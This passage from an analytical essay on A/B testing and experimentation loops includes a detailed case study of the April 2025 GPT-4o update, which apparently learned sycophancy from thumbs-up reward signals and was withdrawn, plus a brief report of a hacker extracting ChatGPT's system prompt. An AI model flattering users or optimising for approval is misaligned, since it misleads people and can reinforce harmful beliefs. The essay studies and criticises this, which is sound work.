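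| System | Human role before a live test | Human role afterwards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Give the agents a research idea | Review the metrics | Wang and colleagues |
| AgentX | Approve, revise, postpone or reject ideas | Review launches and moderate guardrail losses | *AgentX* |
| A/B Agent | Block risks to the system, without judging benefits | Not given | Jiang and colleagues |
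| RecEvolve | Supply ideas if they wish; agents work offline | Not given | Pan and colleagues |
| AgenticRecTune | Review each test | Not given | Wu and colleagues |
| Pinterest | Set goals and choose candidates | Decide what ships | Hou and colleagues |

Reviewing a change before testing it can catch a dangerous setting or an idea that makes no sense. Review is less useful for judging how users will respond, which experienced engineers also find hard to predict. Reviewing 100 tests a week at five minutes each would also take more than eight hours.

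Review after a test depends on what the test measured. Pinterest first asked its agent to make an image-search model better at finding whatever people engage with, especially images they open for a closer look. In live tests with about 10 million users per group, one of the edited models raised closer looks by 6.7% and roughly doubled long visits to outside sites. It also raised the share of shopping products among the images it supplied by 148%, although Pinterest hadn't mentioned products in the goal.

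Engineers then set a new goal that favored saving images and penalized too many clicks and products. The next three models raised saves by 8% to 11%, while the share of products fell by 33% to 40% and long visits by 15% to 25%. These figures cover only images from the edited model. That model also took some attention away from Pinterest's other sources. Engineers could correct the shift towards shopping because the test had counted products.

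## ChatGPT: the 2025 update that tested well and flattered users

Pinterest's test caught an unwanted side effect, but OpenAI had no measure of flattery when it tested an update to its chatbot ChatGPT in April 2025. The tests went well and OpenAI released the update to everyone. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw it because ChatGPT had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

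The update changed GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT used by default. OpenAI published two accounts of it within a week. The short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into one model. In the last training stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

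The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan, and the model can write a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 80 and the flattering one 60. Two new signals, one of them based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each score the candid answer 50 and the flattering one 90.

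| Weights in the total reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 80 | 60 |
| Main signal 75%, thumbs 25% | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| Main signal 85%, second new signal 15% | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Main signal 60%, thumbs 25%, second new signal 15% | 68 | 72 |

The candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one when engineers add either new signal alone. When they add both, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes the model more likely to flatter.

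OpenAI tested its changes in combination, whereas Google's layers can prevent users from seeing two changes together during tests. It ran offline evaluations of the finished model's personality and of skills such as math and coding. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experts on the staff talked to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users received the new model in an A/B test, which recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

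The offline results generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI chose to launch because of the favorable signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

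### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

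The old system prompt may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing the prompt, including an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the flattery may have come from an instruction an employee wrote. But language models can invent text when asked for their instructions, and neither of OpenAI's accounts lists the prompt as a cause.

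The update could have done well in the test and still annoyed many people after the launch because a small minority strongly disliked it. If most people mildly preferred the new answers and 2% strongly disliked them, that 2% would hardly have affected the test's averages. But 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users is 10 million people, who could post screenshots and discover that others had noticed the same thing. People may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it after many answers. OpenAI admits that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, a common weakness of short tests. Neither account gives the A/B test's length or numerical results, or any data on whether ratings and return visits fell after the full release.

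### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that is the most detailed later reporting on the April update. They report that engineers created many candidates for the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on users, and a version known internally as HH stood out.

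Several important claims in the article rest on people whom the reporters don't name:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| In early 2023 OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT |
| The share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025 | The reporters, without naming a source |
| Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily | Four unnamed employees |
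| The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team |
| The team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss HH's sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| Training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked | The reporters, without naming a source; OpenAI's accounts broadly agree |

OpenAI said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with the Slack channel. Both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy by name but the formal review recorded only a concern about tone. If the three employees are right, though, the experts' warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

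OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the usage metric by saying that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable interpretation when someone returns for help with a spreadsheet, but people may also return for praise. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This suggests that frequent use is an unreliable sign that someone is benefiting, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, since lonely people may use a chatbot more to begin with.

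### Training and the decision to launch

The inner loop, training on feedback, probably made the model more flattering. OpenAI, which has the best access to the evidence, cautiously reached the same conclusion, writing that the changes "may have played a part". A firmer test would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports doing this.

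HH reached hundreds of millions of people because of the outer loop, the choice of which version to launch. That loop may also have selected for flattery. If the other finalists flattered people less, and HH won because people liked being flattered, then the A/B tests led to a more sycophantic product than picking a finalist arbitrarily would have. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't describe how the losing versions behaved, so this is a guess.

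The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a reward in training and as a metric in the test. A model that has learned to earn better ratings should do well in such a test whether its answers have become more helpful or only more pleasing. The experts' judgment was more useful here because it didn't depend on those ratings.

The April test may also have compared HH with a version that was already sycophantic. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at math, science and coding. If GG was the control, the test could show only how much HH differed from it. A holdout group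 on a version from 2024 would have let OpenAI measure the combined change.

### Metrics, reviewers or an ordinary mistake

OpenAI mainly describes a gap in measurement, in which its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch the behavior and its A/B tests lacked the right signals. This is true, but the gap was avoidable. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had already instructed its models to avoid the behavior in its own Model Spec.

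The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the reviewers' vibe checks. However, "slightly off" is vague, and experts who object to every update would be easy to ignore. OpenAI hasn't published the real rates, but suppose one update in five has a serious flaw, and the experts object to 90% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update they objected to would then have a 43% chance of a serious flaw (0.18/0.42). That would justify a few more days of testing, though perhaps not abandoning the update.

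The launch could also be seen as an ordinary mistake that OpenAI soon corrected. The company changed the prompt three days after the release began and had restored the earlier version by about the fifth day. Upworthy's faulty randomization, by comparison, lasted more than six months. Because HH was in use so briefly, the harm that can be attributed to it is also limited. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but it describes them as occurring throughout the spring and summer of 2025, when most users had other versions.

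This reading fits HH much better than GG, whose sycophancy OpenAI had only partly dealt with when it ended the emergency. Willison's explanation of the decision to launch HH is the most convincing. A company will always leave some harms unmeasured, and OpenAI had set up the vibe checks to catch problems that evaluations and A/B tests might miss. The vibe checks did catch a problem with HH, but the launch rule let good numbers outweigh them.

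### The new launch rule

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The company can now stop a launch based on the experts' judgment or an imperfect proxy, even when the A/B test looks good. This makes personality something like a guardrail metric, except that people judge whether a model has crossed the limit.

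OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, improve its A/B tests, and let volunteers try some models before release. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using people's feedback. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't specify how serious an expert's objection must be, or who decides when expert judgments and test results conflict.

The next default model, GPT-5, arrived in August 2025. According to the *Times*, it was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested.

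The usage goals remained. In October 2025, according to four unnamed employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal and still block sycophantic models, but the goal makes a warning from the experts harder to accept.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials said in internal meetings they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. It also says that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users,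 the company's usage metric.

### Statsig and the demands for records

In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, a company that sells software for running A/B tests, for $1.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI was already a customer. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says that the software had played a "central role" in how the company released products, and that owning it would speed up experiments. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT. (Statsig may be the measurement company that Turley mentioned, which OpenAI had since bought, but the *Times* doesn't name it.)

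The purchase shows that OpenAI wanted to test more, but the announcement doesn't discuss which metrics should decide a launch. Statsig has since changed hands, and in October 2026 Business News This Week's *Amplitude Appoints Statsig Founder to Board* described it as a platform within Amplitude, an analytics company. Raji was still at OpenAI, where he led advertising and growth. In a post about his new board seat, quoted in Mint's *Meet Vijaye Raji*, he wrote that data helps people make better decisions but "we still need product judgment".

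Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects. In October, eight states sued the company in separate cases. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that lead it to reinforce dangerous beliefs. They have not proved this in court. The April test results could help settle part of the dispute, especially if they show how the rejected versions behaved and how far HH beat them on daily returns.

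In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Such evaluators might well notice that a model flatters people, but they would need the A/B results and the experts' objections to judge why OpenAI chose that model over another.

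## Is the loop a learning algorithm? The cases compared

OpenAI trained GPT-4o with a learning algorithm, then used an A/B test to help decide which version to release. Training and launches both change a product in response to data, but in launches, people propose most of the changes, argue about the results and sometimes ignore them. It isn't obvious that the same mathematics could describe both.

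### Launches as noisy steps

In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025), both at Meta, try to show that the loop can be a learning algorithm. They treat a long series of launches as a form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. That method estimates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. "Stochastic" means that each estimate comes from a random sample of the data, so it is noisy.

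Their imaginary product has one setting, x, which might be the number of ads on a page. Its best value is 0, and the metric falls on either side:

expected metric = optimum − ½rx²

The curvature r determines how fast the metric falls with distance from the optimum. Each proposal moves x by one step, up or down with equal probability, as if employees had no idea which direction was better. A step towards the optimum raises the metric by about rx, so these gains shrink as the product improves. The company tests every proposal with a standard error of σ and launches it if the measured gain exceeds c standard errors.

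If the effects are small compared with the noise, steps towards the optimum pass only slightly more often than steps away from it. On average, each proposal changes the setting by

drift = −θx, where θ = rφ(c)/σ

and φ is again the standard normal density. Since rx is the slope of the metric, the average movement is proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent. The learning rate, which determines how far each step goes for a given slope, is φ(c)/σ, so noisier tests mean slower learning.

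Luck also pushes the setting around. This random movement has a variance of about α per proposal, where α is the chance that a useless change passes the test. The result is a random walk with a pull towards the optimum, which mathematicians call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. After t proposals from a starting value of x₀, the setting has a mean of x₀e^(−θt) and a variance of (α/2θ)(1 − e^(−2θt)), and

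expected metric = optimum − ½r[x₀²e^(−2θt) + (α/2θ)(1 − e^(−2θt))]

The published formula has x₀ instead of x₀², which must be a slip. The average of x² is the square of its mean plus its variance, and without the square the formula gives the wrong loss even at the start. The slip doesn't affect the long-run result, because that term shrinks to nothing. What remains is

long-run loss = rα/4θ = (σ/4) × α/φ(c)

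### Ten thousand proposals

With r = 0.0001%, a standard error of 0.1% and a one-sided threshold of 5%, c is about 1.645. If the setting starts 100 steps from the optimum, the metric is 0.5% below its best value. A step in the right direction gains about 0.01%, a tenth of the standard error. At that distance, 1,000 proposals lead to about 31 launches towards the optimum and 20 away from it, a net gain of about ten steps from 51 launches.

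The walk closes 63% of its distance in 1/θ, or about 9,700, proposals. By then the expected loss has fallen from 0.5% to about 0.08%. The table compares this threshold with a much looser one:

| | 5% threshold | 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals needed to close 63% of the distance | 9,700 | 2,600 |
| Typical distance from the optimum in the long run | 16 steps | 23 steps |
| Long-run loss | 0.012% | 0.026% |
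| Long-run loss if the target's optimum is 50 steps from the true one | 0.137% | 0.151% |

The looser threshold is 3.7 times as fast but doubles the long-run loss. (Ting and Hung write that the stricter one takes "twice as long", which doesn't match their formula.) Ting and Hung conclude that a company should use a loose threshold while a product is far from its optimum and tighten it as the product matures. This partly reconciles the Netflix analysis that favored a threshold near 0.5 with the 0.01 that Airbnb's search team used.

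The last row covers a biased target, such as a metric that counts clicks on ads but not the annoyance they cause. The walk settles around the target's optimum, where the loss is ½ × 0.0001% × 50² = 0.125%, about ten times the loss from noise at the stricter threshold. The bias may go unnoticed for a long time. If the setting starts at 100, the product improves until the setting reaches 50. But if it starts at 20, the loss grows from 0.02% to more than 0.125% while the company's metric rises.

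Precise measurement can make up for only a small bias. With the 5% threshold, a proxy that doubles the ratio of signal to noise does better in the long run only if its optimum is within 11 steps of the true one. Even a proxy with no noise must be within 16 steps. A metric that only shrinks every effect is much safer, because in the model the optimum stays where it was. For example, capping how much any one customer's spending can add is worthwhile if it reduces the noise by more than it reduces the effects.

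Ting and Hung don't fit the model to any real product. Its 10,000 proposals are also a lot for one setting. If Google Search divided 17,000 live experiments a year among 1,000 such settings, each would take about 570 years to get that many. The time is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the loop can tune settings with large effects much sooner. The model shows that launches can follow the slope of a metric even if nobody can predict which ideas will work. It also suggests that tests have had little influence on the many settings whose effects are tiny.

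### Hill climbing, gradient descent and evolution

The experimentation loop resembles several other ways of searching for something better:

| | Source of new versions | Selection | Inheritance | Other memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Small changes to the current version | Keeps a version that scores higher | The best version so far | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | The slope estimated from a sample of data | None; it takes every step | The model's weights | None in the basic form |
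| Biological evolution | Mutation and recombination of genes | Survival and reproduction | Genes | None in the basic account |
| Experimentation loop | Ideas from employees or AI agents | The launch rule, applied to noisy results | The shipped product | Test archives and people's experience |

A company that tests one change at a time most closely resembles hill climbing, and it can get stuck on a low peak in the same way. Gradient descent is more efficient because a single batch of data gives the slope for every weight, while one A/B test gives the slope in only one direction. A company running 500 overlapping tests comes closer to gradient descent, since it estimates 500 slopes from the same users and can launch all the winners together.

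Unlike plain hill climbing, which retains only the best past trial, the loop keeps a record of failures, so a team can look up an old one and try it in a new form. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues found that agents with the full history chose better optimizer settings on average than agents that saw only the best past trial, but the margins of error overlap.

The comparison with evolution owes much to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as "blind variation and selective retention". According to *Without Miracles*, he thought this process was fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Variation is blind in his sense if it happens without foresight of the result, but it need not be random. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, treats blindness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a person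 is to produce an idea, how useful the idea turns out to be, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. By this standard, product ideas are neither fully blind nor produced with much foresight. Employees propose ideas that seem plausible, but at many companies only about one in ten works.

Gabora (2013) argues against Campbell's theory on the grounds that an artist's sketches don't compete as members of one generation, because each sketch changes the criteria for judging the next. This objection mostly doesn't apply to A/B tests, since the control and treatment run at the same time and the company normally chooses the metric beforehand. It is stronger over a decade, because companies revise their metrics and a product comes to contain changes that passed under several standards.

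Economists have applied selection to whole companies. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Similarly, a market keeps companies that make profits, whatever the reasons for their actions. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

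He doubted, however, that a single company could find its best strategy by trial and error. It would have to be able to tell whether each trial had succeeded, which is impossible if conditions change between trials. It would also need a series of steady improvements that led to the best strategy. Otherwise it would get stuck like a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb the rock it is on but may never reach the highest one. Controlled experiments solve the problem of changing conditions, but a company that runs them can still get stuck on a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

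Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that corporations hardly evolve, because they vary and go bankrupt but a successful one can't reproduce whatever made it successful, even when it opens a new division. Bankruptcy also provides little information, since it is one piece of feedback on perhaps billions of decisions. A software company, by contrast, can copy a winning feature exactly to every user, and can use an experiment to attribute a measured effect to one change.

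Branwen describes many systems as two nested processes, a fast one that learns efficiently but may optimize for the wrong goal, and a slow one that corrects it using real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy. A technology company has at least three levels. A model learns from clicks within hours, launches change the model over weeks, and the company succeeds or fails in the market over years. The launch metric is still only a proxy, so an A/B test can't provide the correction that bankruptcy does. The market is also a weak check on very large companies, and regulators forced changes at Booking.com long before customers did.

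### A test for undesigned behavior

The loop could work this way and still produce only what its engineers intended. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, suggest a way to tell whether it does. They argue that a process can regularly satisfy a criterion only through luck, guidance in advance, or selection. They trace guidance itself to earlier selection or luck, but for a product it is enough to ask whether anyone gave the guidance.

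A product behavior therefore counts as undesigned here if nobody specified it, it persists because it improves the metric, and another reasonable metric would have removed it. The table applies this test to the cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Did anyone specify it? | Did the metric keep it? | Would another metric have removed it? | Undesigned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's bug | No | No; it scored well, but only in a test | Probably, if it measured successful searches | No, but a near miss |
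| Booking.com's urgency messages | Each message, yes; hundreds on one site, no | Probably, through conversion | Probably, if it measured the messages' combined effect | The accumulation, probably; single messages, no |
| Upworthy's headlines | Yes, writers chose the style | For single stories; unclear for the style | Possibly, if it measured reading or sharing | No |
| Instagram's surplus notifications | No; a model chose them by predicted clicks | Probably | Yes; a new measure reduced them | Probably |
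| GPT-4o's flattery | Apparently not; the Model Spec discouraged it | Probably, in training and at launch | Probably, if it measured sycophancy | Probably |
| YouTube's new reward | No engineer did; an agent wrote it | Yes, after live tests | Unknown, because the metrics are secret | Undecided |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of harm, although the update that made it flatter users lasted only days. The evidence on notifications is better in one respect, because Instagram changed its measure. The conclusion about Booking.com rests mainly on one former employee's account.

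Companies rarely run the same product under two different targets, so there is little direct evidence on whether another metric would have removed a behavior. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes a rough example from Facebook. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, and Facebook measured these interactions partly with surveys. Facebook had already changed its video recommendations with this aim in late 2017, and estimated that the changes cut time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. If that is right, the old goal had sustained a lot of viewing that the new one did not favor. But Facebook published no figures on whether meaningful interactions increased.

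YouTube's reward is harder to classify because an agent wrote the formula and could state a reason for it. Wang and colleagues say that there were about a hundred signals and combinations to try, and that engineers often spent months on unpromising ones. The effect on what people watch would be the undesigned part, but Google hasn't described it. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer loop that does the main design work from one that only adjusts a few numbers in a human design. Most A/B testing is closer to adjustment. An agent that rewrites a reward is somewhat closer to design, though people still built the rest of the recommender.

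Researchers have deliberately built learning algorithms with this structure. In OpenAI's *Evolved Policy Gradients*, an inner loop learns a task, such as moving a robot's gripper to a target, by minimizing a loss function. An outer loop measures how well the trained agent did and adjusts the loss function for the next round. YouTube's system similarly adjusts a reward, but it has to measure success by what people watch, which is much less certain than whether a gripper has reached its target.

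### How well the objections hold up

People write nearly every variant and can veto any winner. That makes it reasonable to call a single urgency message or headline designed, but selection still works on variants that people wrote. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* points out that evolution follows from varied trials and the removal of bad ones, "whether guided by foreknowledge or not". Employees wrote each message for a reason, but the tests help explain why a site ended up with hundreds of them. The veto is a more serious limit because it adds human judgment to the launch rule. YouTube stood by its decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos even though watch time fell. OpenAI launched GPT-4o even though its experts had noticed that something was wrong with it.

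Many changes also launch regardless of their test results. Bing's launch and success rates suggest that perhaps half of its launches weren't wins. Ting and Hung leave such launches out, but they can be added to the example with the 5% threshold. If 5% of all proposals launched whatever their result, they would make up about half of all launches. As long as they were split equally between the two directions, the walk would be only about 5% slower, and the long-run loss would double to 0.025%.

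The objection is stronger if more of those launches move the setting in one direction than the other. With 55% going the same way, the setting would settle about 51 steps from the optimum and lose another 0.13%, as much as with the biased target. A slight preference among managers can therefore outweigh thousands of tests when effects are tiny. Tests have more influence when a wrong decision shows up clearly in the results.

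Users and rivals change too, so the optimum moves. Suppose it moves by one step every 100 proposals. With the 5% threshold, the setting would trail the optimum by about 97 steps, and the loss would be 0.47%. With the 40% threshold, it would trail by 26 steps, and the loss would be only 0.03%, in addition to the usual loss from noise. A mature product in a fast-changing market may therefore need a looser threshold than Ting and Hung recommend. The loop can still learn, but much of what it learned earlier will be out of date, and companies seldom retest old launches.

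Most gains are also very small, but they can add up because they point in the same direction. Stray quotes a YouTube vice-president as saying that engineers looked for changes that raised watch time by as little as 0.2%, and found about 150 in 2016. If each gained 0.2% and the effects compounded, watch time would rise by about 35%. 150 steps of the same size in random directions would typically change it by only about 2.4%, up or down. The real total was probably different, because picking winners exaggerates their measured gains and changes can interact. But even a tenth of the estimated gain, 3.5%, would be more than random steps usually produce.

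### Wikipedia's different target

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has used the same method with a different goal. It wanted newcomers to publish edits that experienced volunteers wouldn't have to repair or undo. In late 2025 it tested three prompts that appear while people are editing. Paste Check warns against copying text that may be under copyright, Reference Check asks for a source, and Tone Check flags promotional or insulting language.

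When Paste Check appeared, the share of edits that other editors reverted fell by 18%. Reference Check made desktop users about twice as likely to add a source or explain why they hadn't, and phone users 17.5 times as likely. Tone Check raised the rate of constructive edits by 6.2% overall and by 14.8% among newer users. Paste Check and Reference Check are now standard on every Wikipedia, and newcomers to the French, Japanese and Portuguese editions get Tone Check. The foundation dropped two ideas for its mobile site, a table of contents and sections that open by default, because neither had the expected effect.

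All three prompts interrupt someone who is about to publish. A company that counted edits, or time without interruptions, might have rejected them for the same reason that Instagram reportedly didn't turn on Take a Break by default. Wikipedia also has an unusual advantage because other volunteers judge each edit after publication, so its metric can include their judgment, whereas Upworthy's clicks included no such judgment.

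This target also has weaknesses. If a prompt drives away newcomers who would have made poor edits, the share of reverted edits falls, but so might the number of people who eventually become good editors. The Wikimedia Foundation gives no figures for abandoned edits or for how many newcomers returned. Its employees also designed the prompts to do what the tests measured, so the successes came from deliberate design rather than from behavior that emerged through selection.

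### Optimizing without having a goal

A loop can keep raising watch time without wanting people to watch more. Bickhard and Campbell reserve explanations by purpose for cases with an agent that can have purposes. Selection needs no such agent. Alchian gives the example of plants that grow on the sunny side of a building because leaves with more light grow faster, without any awareness that that side is better.

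The experimentation loop optimizes in this sense, because its launches raise the chosen metric more reliably than chance would. It does this without a model of the best product and without planning ahead. A designer may accept a loss this year to make a redesign possible next year, but under a rule that launches only winners, that losing first step would never launch. AI agents are a partial exception, since they read a written goal and use past results to choose the next test. An agent could plan several tests in advance, but its engineers supply the goal and the metrics used to judge its success.

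The distinction also affects what can go wrong. Campbell also warned that people exploit a measure once it becomes a target, and *Building less-flawed metrics* discusses this together with a similar warning by the economist Charles Goodhart. An employee who exploits a metric does so on purpose, whereas Bing's bug raised queries and revenue without anyone trying to. A company that looks only for employees gaming their targets would miss a failure like this.

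The loop also does not resist changes to its metric. If a company changes the metric, later tests select for the new one, although changes that have already launched stay in the product. Any resistance comes from the people around the loop, who, unlike the loop, have goals. OpenAI's managers, for example, reportedly still wanted growth in daily users after they withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.
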